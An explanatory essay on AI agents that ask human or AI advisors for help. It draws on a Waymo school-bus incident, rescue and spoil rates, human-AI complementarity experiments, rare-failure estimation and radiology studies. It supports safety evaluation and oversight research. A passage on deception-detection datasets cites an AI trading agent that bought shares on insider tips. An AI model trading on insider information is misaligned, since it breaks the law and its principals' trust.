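# Safe learning when the advisor is weakest exactly where help is requested

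## Agents that ask for help, and advisors who may not know

An AI system that acts in the world will eventually meet a situation it has not learned to handle. A common safety measure is to let the system stop and ask a human or another AI model what to do, so that it doesn't have to learn about dangerous mistakes by making them. How well this works depends on the quality of the answers. The advisor's general skill is a poor guide to that quality, because the system asks mainly about its strangest and hardest cases, and the advisor may be bad at those.

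### A question about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was facing the other way and had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo car stopped first, and three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a human who answers queries from cars on the road: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

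*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the source for all this. It is a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and it gives no reason for the wrong answer. The NTSB had not named a probable cause by early December 2026. That is consistent with the estimate by the safety specialist Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the final report would take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB has not made the determination reported in the headline of a trade magazine article, School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

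The incident was one of many. Eight days later, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars. In November the national road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). That query is about whether a 2025 software fix worked, and it may not explain the assistant's "No". Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

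Several explanations remain open. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey on his inquiry into seven self-driving companies, raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the assistant an outdated picture. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay to its US centers at about 150 milliseconds. Since the bus was standing still, the delay would have mattered only if it was far longer than usual. The wording of the question may be a more likely explanation. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could be the answer to either.

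The case contains nearly every part of the general problem. The *agent* is the learning system that acts and can choose to ask for help, here the car's driving software. The *advisor* is the human or model that answers, which other writers call a mentor, expert, teacher or labeler. The agent asks by sending a *request*, and the *help region* is the set of situations where it does so.

A *fallback action* is what the agent does, usually stopping, when neither its own judgment nor the advisor's is reliable. In Austin, stopping would have had almost no downside, since the car was empty and had already stopped. Waymo wrote to Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they lose a stable connection, and its competitor Zoox described a similar maneuver in its letter (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Those fallbacks respond to a lost connection, but in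 Austin the connection worked and the answer was wrong.

The remaining term is *trap*, a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost. The Austin violations came close to a trap at most. In another of them, Claims Journal reported, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. If it had hit the student, no later good driving would have made up for the harm.

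### Why the agent asks at all

Machines often learn by trial and error, where an agent tries an action, sees what reward follows, and adjusts. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error. Under that assumption, the agent can safely try everything, because early mistakes have a negligible effect in the long run.

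Traps break the assumption, as their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows. An agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent has seen nothing that tells it which is which. Whatever rule it uses to choose, under at least one of the two ways to assign these rewards to the actions, it expects to lose at least T/2 over T steps compared with choosing the better action. Its expected average loss per step stays at 1/2 or more however long it runs, because anything it learns after the first step comes too late to help.

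The agent could practice in a simulator, where every error is recoverable, but Plaut and colleagues reply that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations after deployment. Its designers could also give it a list of the disastrous actions in advance, if such a list exists. Otherwise, the agent has to get the missing information from outside when it makes the choice, and the natural way to do that is to ask. In Heaven or Hell, a single answer from someone who knows removes the entire loss.

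Now suppose the advisor is right only with probability q. An agent that follows the advice expects to lose (1 − q)T. At q = 0.95, asking is well worth it. At q = 0.5, the advice is no better than a coin flip, and below that it is worse. The case for asking therefore depends on how reliable the advisor is on that particular choice.

Formal guarantees don't remove this dependence. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. They measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent collects and the reward the mentor would have collected. They allow the mentor to be suboptimal, so an agent that follows its mentor into a trap has zero regret by this measure, because the mentor would have ended up there too.

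### Why both may be weak in the same place

The agent decides when to ask, so its weaknesses determine which cases the advisor sees. Waymo, for example, has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, and they answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously. If the advisor's errors were unrelated to the agent's, this selection would be harmless, and an advisor who is right 95% of the time would be right on about 95% of requests. There are several reasons to expect a lower rate.

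The most obvious reason an advisor may not know the answer is that the situation is rare. Koopman describes school buses as comparatively rare situations with their own driving rules, since a stop sign on the side of a bus means something different from one on a post. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in Education Week (2026), said that its cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters every week. But a situation that is routine for a fleet can still be unusual for the person who has to answer, because the software handles most cases alone. Waymo wrote in its letter to the senator that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant replies. The assistant's answer matters only in the remaining cases, and any one assistant may have seen few like them.

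Some cases are also hard for anybody. Waymo's cars ask for help when they meet an "ambiguous situation", in the letter's words. If the scene itself is ambiguous, as with a faded sign or a police officer's half-finished gesture, two good drivers will disagree about it too. The Austin case does not look like an example, since the NTSB recorded clear weather, a dry road and daylight.

A remote advisor usually relies on the agent's own sensors, so both can miss the same things and be misled by the same evidence. Zoox's letter describes a tool that shows its assistants what the car sees and hears. This helps them understand what is confusing the car, but it can't show them a stop arm that a parked truck hides from the camera. Four cars had driven past the Austin bus by the time the assistant replied, and passing traffic suggests to both software and humans that there is nothing to stop for. The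 NTSB has not said whether this influenced the car or the assistant.

Waymo's assistants work under time pressure. They typically answer within seconds, and the company measures their performance by correctness and handling time. People take longer to recognize an unfamiliar case, so a habit of answering quickly could do considerable harm on unusual requests, even if it does none on routine ones. Nobody has shown that this happened in Austin.

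The least visible reason applies when the agent learned from its advisor. For example, a system that learns to read X-rays from one radiologist's past diagnoses is confident wherever she was consistent, even where she was consistently wrong, so it never asks her about those errors. It is unsure largely where she was unsure herself and gave different diagnoses for similar images, and those are the images it sends to her. An AI advisor that shares training data with the agent has the same defect.

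Many human drivers fail to stop for school buses, but this is weak evidence about the human assistant, because a driver in a hurry may see the stop arm and go anyway. School Bus Fleet relays that Austin recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger cars.

### Why their errors may differ

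Waymo's records contain a good example of an error that a human would be unlikely to share. The company traced an earlier group of school bus violations to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predict the behavior of other road users. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the change affected a feature that keeps the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behavior.

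Hardly anyone who knows what a stop arm is for would reason like that. On these cases a human advisor, even a hurried one, should have been right almost every time. There is a catch, which is that an advisor can help only if the agent asks, and software that has concluded it ought to move has no evident reason to ask anyone. (The January incident came after Waymo had replaced this software, so the same explanation need not apply.)

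Differences of this kind come from different training, and a designer can also create them by giving the advisor different information. Koopman mentions that online apps track school buses. An assistant who could see such an app would know that a bus was at the stop, whatever the camera showed. A person who drives the street every day has local knowledge that the car lacks. A second AI model can also be the advisor, as long as its makers trained it on different data or connected it to different sensors.

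So the agent and the advisor will share some errors and not others. The proportion they share depends on the kind of case, and nobody can work it out from the advisor's general reputation.

### Counting over 1,000 cases

A made-up example shows how far off the advisor's general reputation can be. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 cases and asks for help on 50, and we have a record for each of the 1,000 of what the agent would have done alone, what the advisor would have answered, and what was right.

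| Does the agent ask? | Agent alone would be | Cases | Advisor right | Advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Right | 940 | 920 | 20 |
| No | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Yes | Right | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Yes | Wrong | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| **All cases** | | **1,000** | **950** | **50** |

The advisor is right on 950 of the 1,000 cases, or 95%. It is right on 13 + 9 = 22 of the 50 cases the agent sends it, or 44%.

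Alone, the agent would make 40 errors. With the advisor's help it makes 38, so it interrupts the advisor 50 times to avoid two errors. A designer who assumed that the advisor's 95% accuracy applied to these requests would expect it to get 47 or 48 of the 50 right, and would predict a total of 12 or 13 errors.

Two rates explain the result. The *rescue rate*, written q0, is the share of cases the agent would get wrong that the advisor gets right. Among the requests this is 9 out of 30, or 30%. The *spoil rate*, written 1 − q1, is the share of cases the agent would get right that the advisor gets wrong, here 7 out of 20, or 35%. If the agent alone would be wrong on a share e of its requests, then following the advice every time changes its accuracy on those requests by

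e · q0 − (1 − e)(1 − q1).

With e = 0.6, this comes to 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04, or two cases in 50. If the advisor were slightly worse, asking would be harmful.

The advisor's spoil rate depends on which cases are counted. Over all 1,000 cases, the same advisor has a spoil rate of 27 in 960, under 3%. That rate makes the advice look almost harmless, but it comes from easy cases on which the agent doesn't ask for help.

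An advisor that is right 95% of the time on average could do far worse than 44% on the requests it receives. If the advisor errs on a share ε of all cases and the agent sends it a share h of them, its accuracy on requests is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − ε/h. For an agent that sends 20% of its cases to this advisor, that guarantee is 75%. For an agent that sends 5%, it is zero, because in 1,000 cases all 50 of the advisor's errors could fall within the 50 requests. The average therefore becomes less useful to a designer as the agent improves and asks less often. Waymo reports this trend, with requests per mile falling over time.

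In the Austin bus case, the assistant's answer of "No" belongs in one of two cells of a table like this one. The assistant either overturned a correct decision, if the car would have stayed put without an answer, or failed to correct a wrong one, if the car would have driven on anyway. We can't tell which from the NTSB's account. Overall rates are also hard to find. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness but gave the senator no figures, and all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often their cars get help.

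## Measuring the advisor on the cases it will be asked about

A rescue rate or a spoil rate takes one division to compute, but the records are harder to get. They have to show the right answer to each case and what the agent and the advisor would each have answered. A log of requests and replies contains only the advisor's answer.

### Filling in the four cells

A designer starts with a sample of cases from the setting where the agent will work. The agent answers all of them, including those on which it would normally ask for help, and the designer stores its answers. The advisor then answers the same cases under working conditions, with the usual screen and time limit, and sees the agent's answer only if real requests will include it. Once someone has graded both sets of answers, every case belongs in one of four cells:

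| | Advisor right | Advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | a | b |
| **Agent wrong** | c | d |

The rescue rate is c/(c + d) and the spoil rate is b/(a + b). The table also gives the highest accuracy that any rule for choosing between the two answers can reach, which is 1 − d/N over N cases. A perfect selector would pick the right answer whenever either the agent or the advisor has it, so it would fail only on the d cases.

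*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls c/N the *opportunity* and b/N the *risk*, and shows that the perfect selector is more accurate than the better of the two sources by the smaller of these values. The selector gets a + b + c cases right, the agent alone a + b and the advisor alone a + c, so the selector gets c more cases right than the agent and b more than the advisor. If b or c is close to zero, even perfect selection adds almost no accuracy over the better source.

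The designer needs this table for the help region in particular. In the made-up example of 1,000 cases, the agent and the advisor are both wrong on 21 of the 50 requests. A perfect selector between them would therefore be right on 58% of the requests, compared with 44% for the advisor alone.

### A small coding model and a larger one

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) measured all four cells for a pair of AI coding models. The agent was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the advisor was the 7-billion-parameter version. The agent attempted 257 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, and the advisor attempted all the same tasks, even those the agent had already solved. A task counted as solved if the code passed its tests.

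The small model failed 97 tasks, and the large one rescued 54 of them, or 55.7%. Overall, the large model solved 80.9% of the tasks, which is 208. It must therefore have solved 208 − 54 = 154 of the 160 tasks that the small model got right, or about 96%. That completes the table:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small model right** | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| **Small model wrong** | 54 | 43 | 97 |
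| **Total** | 208 | 49 | 257 |

The 80.9% is an average of 96% on one group of tasks and 56% on the other, so it describes neither group well. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the large model would have solved about 78 of the 97 tasks that the other model failed.

Perfect selection between the two models would solve 214 tasks, or 83.3%. Giving every task to the large model already solves 208, so the main benefit of selection here is to reduce computation. Shaikh tested a selector that tracked the small model's uncertainty as it wrote and handed the task over once the estimated chance of success fell below one half. It handed over 37% of tasks and reached 74.7% accuracy, a net gain of about 32 tasks over the small model alone, out of a possible 54. Because it abandoned failing attempts early, the system generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model did alone.

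Shaikh also ran a simulation in which the large model succeeds 90% of the time, however hard the task is. The combined system reached 96%, six points above the large model alone. Shaikh warns against giving this margin any weight, because it comes from holding that success rate constant. A designer who simulates an agent with a fixed advisor accuracy will get the same inflated result.

This result comes from one pair of models in one family, tested in one run on one benchmark. With only 97 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the rescue rate is roughly 46% to 65%, and that accounts only for sampling error. An advisor from another family might share fewer of the small model's failures.

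### People as advisors to an AI

Shi and colleagues took the same measurements with human advisors. They assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them close to the work of overseeing AI, such as judging whether an AI's message to its user is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The 416 raters, recruited through the online platform Prolific, gave 35,613 judgments. A committee of three raters decided each item by plurality vote. The AI models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

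Committees working without AI assistance were right on 62.5% of all items, and Sonnet on 65.3%. The committees were right on only 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong. Given their overall accuracy, this implies they were right on about 76% of the items Sonnet got right, a spoil rate of 24%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of all items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A selector that always chose the correct answer when either source had it would therefore score 78.0%. That is nearly 13 points above Sonnet's own accuracy, a far larger possible gain than in Shaikh's experiment.

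These figures don't measure human judgment in general. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the items are hard by design, and the raters were lay people (the next section covers trained experts). The rescue rate is also specific to these raters and this AI model. A stronger model would leave a different and probably harder set of errors, so a designer has to measure the rate again whenever the agent changes.

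The rates differed sharply between kinds of case, even within one dataset. On household tasks with explicitly specified objects and actions, the human committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused two that they accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet was right and the committees wrong 15 times, and the reverse happened once. The same people would therefore be excellent advisors when the robot is about to do something dangerous but poor ones when the action is harmless. A single table for the whole dataset would not show this difference, so it helps to split the cases by what the agent is proposing to do.

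Choosing an advisor by accuracy alone would also pick the wrong one. The committees were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets. This is because errors were less correlated between humans and models (0.41) than between the two models (0.60), where 0 means two sources fail independently and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. In Shaikh's table, the correlation comes to about 0.50. Pairing a model with the committees gave a ceiling of 78% to 79% on held-out items, compared with 74.9% for pairing the two models.

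### Advisors who have seen the AI's suggestions

Other raters worked with two kinds of AI assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale but no indication of Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks and filled in the parts it was confident about. The spoil rates below follow from the published figures.

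| Committee | Right on all items | Rescue rate | Spoil rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 24% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 16% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 22% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | 11% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the rescue rate fell by about 15 points under both methods. The assisted committees agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. An agent that asks mainly about cases it would get wrong is therefore worse off with the assisted committees. Suppose it would be wrong on 60% of its requests and the Sonnet rates applied to those requests. By the formula from the previous section, always following the unassisted committee would raise its accuracy on requests by 12.5 points, while always following the assisted one would raise it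 by 5.8.

In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager, so the correct verdict was that the report was not deceptive. All three unassisted raters got this right. The three assisted raters saw a panel from Sonnet that listed both verdicts with a rationale for each, and all three chose the wrong one. Seeing the correct answer listed generally did little to help raters. On the deception dataset that includes this item, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was correct, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed candidate picked the correct one.

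Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They collected the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random, so part of the difference may come from who took part. Each method also used only one of the models. Two drops of this size are unlikely to be chance, but confirming that the assistance caused them would require a randomized experiment.

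Even before the cause is settled, a designer can test the advisor with the request exactly as the agent will send it. The Waymo car's question in Austin included an interpretation of the scene, so an accuracy test that showed assistants only the video would have measured a different task.

### Why the ceiling is hard to reach

Unlike a perfect selector, a real one has to estimate which source is right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-AI pairing. For each, they used the selection rule that did best on the test items, which biases the results upward. The average was still 0.3 percentage points below using the better single source.

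The AI's stated confidence, the usual clue to whether its answer is right, was a weak one. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, where guessing would give 50%. One of the fitted rules chose Gemini's answer on every item and so missed all 418 corrections that humans could have made. Unfortunately, misses were most common on the three datasets about unsafe actions and deception, where three different selection rules all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, the same rules jointly missed only 3% to 4%.

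Adding advisors raises the best achievable accuracy only if they solve cases on which all the others fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17. No method of choosing among their answers could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy on that set. The correlations between pairs of models predicted joint failure on only about 2% of problems, but Chen counted 5%, so a designer with several advisors has to count joint failures directly.

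Majority voting among models is also unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two wrong models give the same answer about 60% of the time on a different collection of tests.

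### How much a clean record proves

The cases that matter most are rare, so their cells in the table contain few observations. In the made-up help region, the advisor's 30% rescue rate is based on only 30 agent errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%, so the advisor could be nearly useless or fairly good.

Finding that agent's errors takes far fewer cases if the designer samples from its requests instead of from all cases. The agent errs on 4% of all cases and on 60% of its requests, so a designer who wants to see 60 errors would need about 1,500 random cases but only 100 requests.

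Suppose an advisor has answered 60 dangerous cases without error. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of a clean record would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The record is therefore just enough to rule out error rates above 5% at 95% confidence. An advisor with a 4% error rate would still produce such a record about 9% of the time. In general, after n cases without error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate p is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

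It takes 299 cases without an error to show that an error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Only cases of the kind in question count. If an assistant has given 10,000 correct answers and 60 of them were about school buses, those 60 show only that its error rate on school buses is below 5%.

The cases must also be roughly independent and representative of the real ones. Kaur (2026) explains this condition for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Sixty video clips of one bus stop on one afternoon provide far less evidence than 60 independent cases. Kaur also calculates how much a clean record should change our estimate of the error rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 cases without an error cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14, but if it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, they cut those odds by only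 about a quarter.

Some of this effort is avoidable when the advisor is a model, because a tester can question it as often as needed and even modify it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which test problems tend to produce failures, samples more of them, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 samples per model typically contain no failures, which isn't enough to establish the failure rate. Its method modifies the model to make the failure common, measures the rate in the modified model, and uses that to estimate the rate in the original. With human advisors, a tester can use only the first approach, giving them more of the hard cases and weighting the results accordingly.

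### Auditing cases the agent would not have sent

An advisor's record covers only the cases the agent chose to send. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem, which statisticians call selective labels, where the data for judging a decision system come from the system's own decisions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model with this problem, which receives the right answer only for the questions it passes to a human expert, and only once the expert has worked through the queue.

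Such a record can be good enough for the current help region if someone has stored what the agent would have done and later establishes the truth. It contains no evidence about the errors the agent makes without asking. It also can't show how well the advisor would do if the agent asked for help with twice as many cases, because the added cases would be of a different kind.

The designer can measure the advisor with random audits, which pick some cases by lottery, whether or not the agent wanted help, and record the advisor's answer and the correct answer for each. A case with a 1% chance of being picked counts as 100 cases, and one with a 10% chance counts as ten. This weighting lets the designer audit dangerous kinds of cases more heavily without distorting the totals.

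Suppose the made-up agent has met 100,000 cases in the same proportions as before and has asked for help on 5,000. Auditing 1% of the remaining 95,000 would cover 950 cases, about ten of which should be agent errors. The designer would then estimate that the agent made about 1,000 errors on cases where it didn't ask for help, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 500 to 1,800. This would show that the problem exists and how large it is, but ten errors are too few to estimate how many of the 1,000 the advisor would have caught.

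The audit needn't put anyone at risk, since nobody has to act on the advisor's answer. But it has to look like ordinary work, or it will measure how carefully people answer when they know they are being tested. Waymo, for instance, could put recordings of school bus stops into its assistants' normal queue, with the usual wording and time pressure.

How much to audit depends on how much each answer costs and how quickly the advisor changes. When there are several advisors, *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the expense with an algorithm that decides which one to consult for each case and with what probability, so that it requests at most one answer per case. The experiments in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) use an exploration rate of 10/√t at step t, capped at one half, which falls to 10% after 10,000 cases and 1% after a million. A shrinking rate makes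 sense if the advisor stays the same. But human advisors change jobs and get tired, and companies update AI advisors, so a designer has reason never to let the audit rate fall to zero.

### When the right answer is missing

Software tests can show whether code works, and the NTSB could establish afterwards that the bus in Austin had its lights on. Many cases have no such check. Counting an answer as right because the agent and the advisor agree on it would treat every error they share as a correct answer, making the advisor look best where it is least useful.

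Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much agreement can hide. If two sources have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two sources have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 5% if the better source shares all its errors with the other. The rate at which both are wrong can therefore differ tenfold for the same individual error rates.

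Contradictions can reveal some of the errors that models share without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is true. In tests with 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 11% were. The 11% is a lower limit because the method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

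Even where a reference answer exists, it may be wrong, and a small error rate in the answer key can greatly distort the measured rescue rate. In the 1,000-case example, the agent makes 40 errors and the advisor would correct 17 of them, a rescue rate of 42.5%. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question and 2% of the reference answers are wrong. About 19 cases that the agent got right now look like agent errors. The advisor was also right on nearly all of them, so it looks wrong too, and the measured rescue rate drops to about 29%. Fixing this takes fairly little work, because another grader can recheck only the 58 or so cases that look like agent errors. The other 942 are likely to contain fewer than one real agent error.

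Errors in data handling can do as much damage, as Shi and colleagues found in their study. On one dataset, they at first counted some older ratings as unassisted, which gave the unassisted committees about seven members instead of three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so the mistake reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another dataset, their software silently discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of the ratings from people using Gemini's subtasks, because their screen limited what they could type. This difference accounted for most of that method's apparent advantage on the dataset.

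## How human experts and AI models perform on rare and dangerous cases

A designer usually has to choose an advisor before there has been time to measure its performance. The choice then depends on whether the designer believes that experts are most useful in unusual cases or that they perform worst in them. There is evidence for both beliefs, but on balance, rarity seems to make human experts worse. AI advisors have the further problem that they often make the same mistakes as the agent.

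### Why experts might be better on rare cases

A system that learns from labeled examples needs many of them, and there are few examples of rare cases. People can learn a new category from a handful of examples or a paragraph in a textbook. In 2019 the radiologist Curtis Langlotz argued that his profession would remain relevant because radiologists know the "long tail" of diseases, which are individually uncommon but together affect a large share of patients. Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*, call this the *long-tail hypothesis*. They add that similar arguments apply to driving, where people can use knowledge from outside driving to understand an unfamiliar scene. For example, a driver who has never seen a mattress on a motorway can still recognize one.

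Daniel Kahneman had studied how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition is often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that visible cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Chess players meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor sign of whether the intuition is correct.

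A rare case can meet the first condition, a regular environment, and still fail the second, enough practice with feedback. An extended stop arm with flashing lights always means the same thing, so the environment is regular. But an assistant who has answered only three questions about stop arms has had little practice, and one who is never told when an answer is wrong learns little from practice.

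Some evidence suggests that feedback matters more than experience. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* compared 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms and found no effect of years of experience or annual reading volume. Radiologists who received feedback had higher *specificity* (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) but no measurable advantage in *sensitivity* (the share of cancers detected). But the confidence interval for sensitivity was very wide, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

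Kahneman and Klein's conditions are about fast, intuitive judgment. An advisor with time to look up a rule or reason from general knowledge may do well on a case nobody has practiced. The long-tail hypothesis is therefore more plausible for advisors who can take an hour to answer than for those who have a few seconds.

### Rare diseases on chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases from Stanford's hospital. Each radiologist read an average of about 46 cases without AI assistance and assessed each case for 79 conditions. The researchers compared the radiologists with two AI systems. The older, CheXpert, was trained to detect 12 conditions from labeled images. The newer, CheXzero, was trained on about 377,000 X-rays and their written reports, so it can assess X-rays for conditions that nobody labeled in its training data.

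The measure was *concordance* with a panel of specialists in chest radiology. Take one disease and two cases, and suppose the panel's average probability of the disease is higher for the first case. Concordance is the share of such pairs that the radiologist or AI system puts in the same order. If p is the reader's probability and p̄ the panel's, then for cases i and j

C = Pr(pᵢ > pⱼ | p̄ᵢ > p̄ⱼ),

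with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect agreement on the order scores 1.

The radiologists averaged 0.58 and CheXzero 0.67. To test the effect of rarity, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the 12 conditions that CheXpert covers into three groups of four, with prevalence below 2%, from 2% to 5.5%, and above 5.5%. The radiologists did modestly but significantly better on the more common conditions. CheXzero's performance depended less on prevalence, and it beat the radiologists in all three groups. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against the long-tail hypothesis, at least for chest X-rays.

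The gap between 0.58 and 0.67 is hard to interpret because concordance depends only on the order of the probabilities. Ranking a 2% case above a 1% case counts as much as ranking a 90% case above a 1% case. A radiologist who thinks a rare disease is absent from both X-rays may well enter the same number twice, which scores half a point, while an AI system's finely graded scores rarely tie. To use invented percentages, suppose a radiologist who is very good at telling sick patients from healthy ones ties on 80% of pairs and orders 90% of the others correctly. Their concordance would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, the average in the study, so a score near 0.5 need not mean near-random diagnosis.

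The study also had few clear examples of the rarest diseases. For 45 of the 79 conditions, the panel didn't put the probability above 50% in any case. The study could therefore measure how readers ranked faint suspicions of these conditions, but it could rarely test whether they would recognize a clear example, which is the ability Langlotz credited radiologists with. The panel also consists of radiologists, so an error common to the whole profession would count as the right answer.

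Radiologists compare better with the older AI system, CheXpert, whose 12 conditions make up less than 60% of positive findings. CheXpert scored 0.72 on those conditions, but if it has to guess on the other 67, its average falls below 0.54, which is worse than the radiologists' average. So the long-tail hypothesis seems right for narrow systems but doubtful for broad ones, and the human advisor's advantage on rare cases will probably shrink as the agent's training gets broader. However, none of these averages gives a rescue rate, and a radiologist who is worse overall could still catch many of CheXzero's errors.

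### Searching for something that is almost never there

The chest X-ray study compares different diseases, and the rare ones may simply be harder to see. Visual search experiments avoid this problem by keeping the target the same and changing how often it appears. In a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time, and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* lists these figures along with several replications.

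Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran the best test on experts, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast-imaging radiologists at a hospital. Cancer usually appeared in about 0.3% of the radiologists' screening cases, and the added cases raised this only to about 1%. Each added case went to one radiologist, and none of the radiologists reported recognizing one as a test. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

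| | Cancer in about 1% of cases | Cancer in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers missed** | 30% | 12% |
| **Healthy cases flagged** | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible to people with the same training. Prevalence wasn't the only difference between the settings. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues reasonably reply that this should, if anything, have made the readers less careful. But people who know they are being tested may also look harder, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of prevalence.

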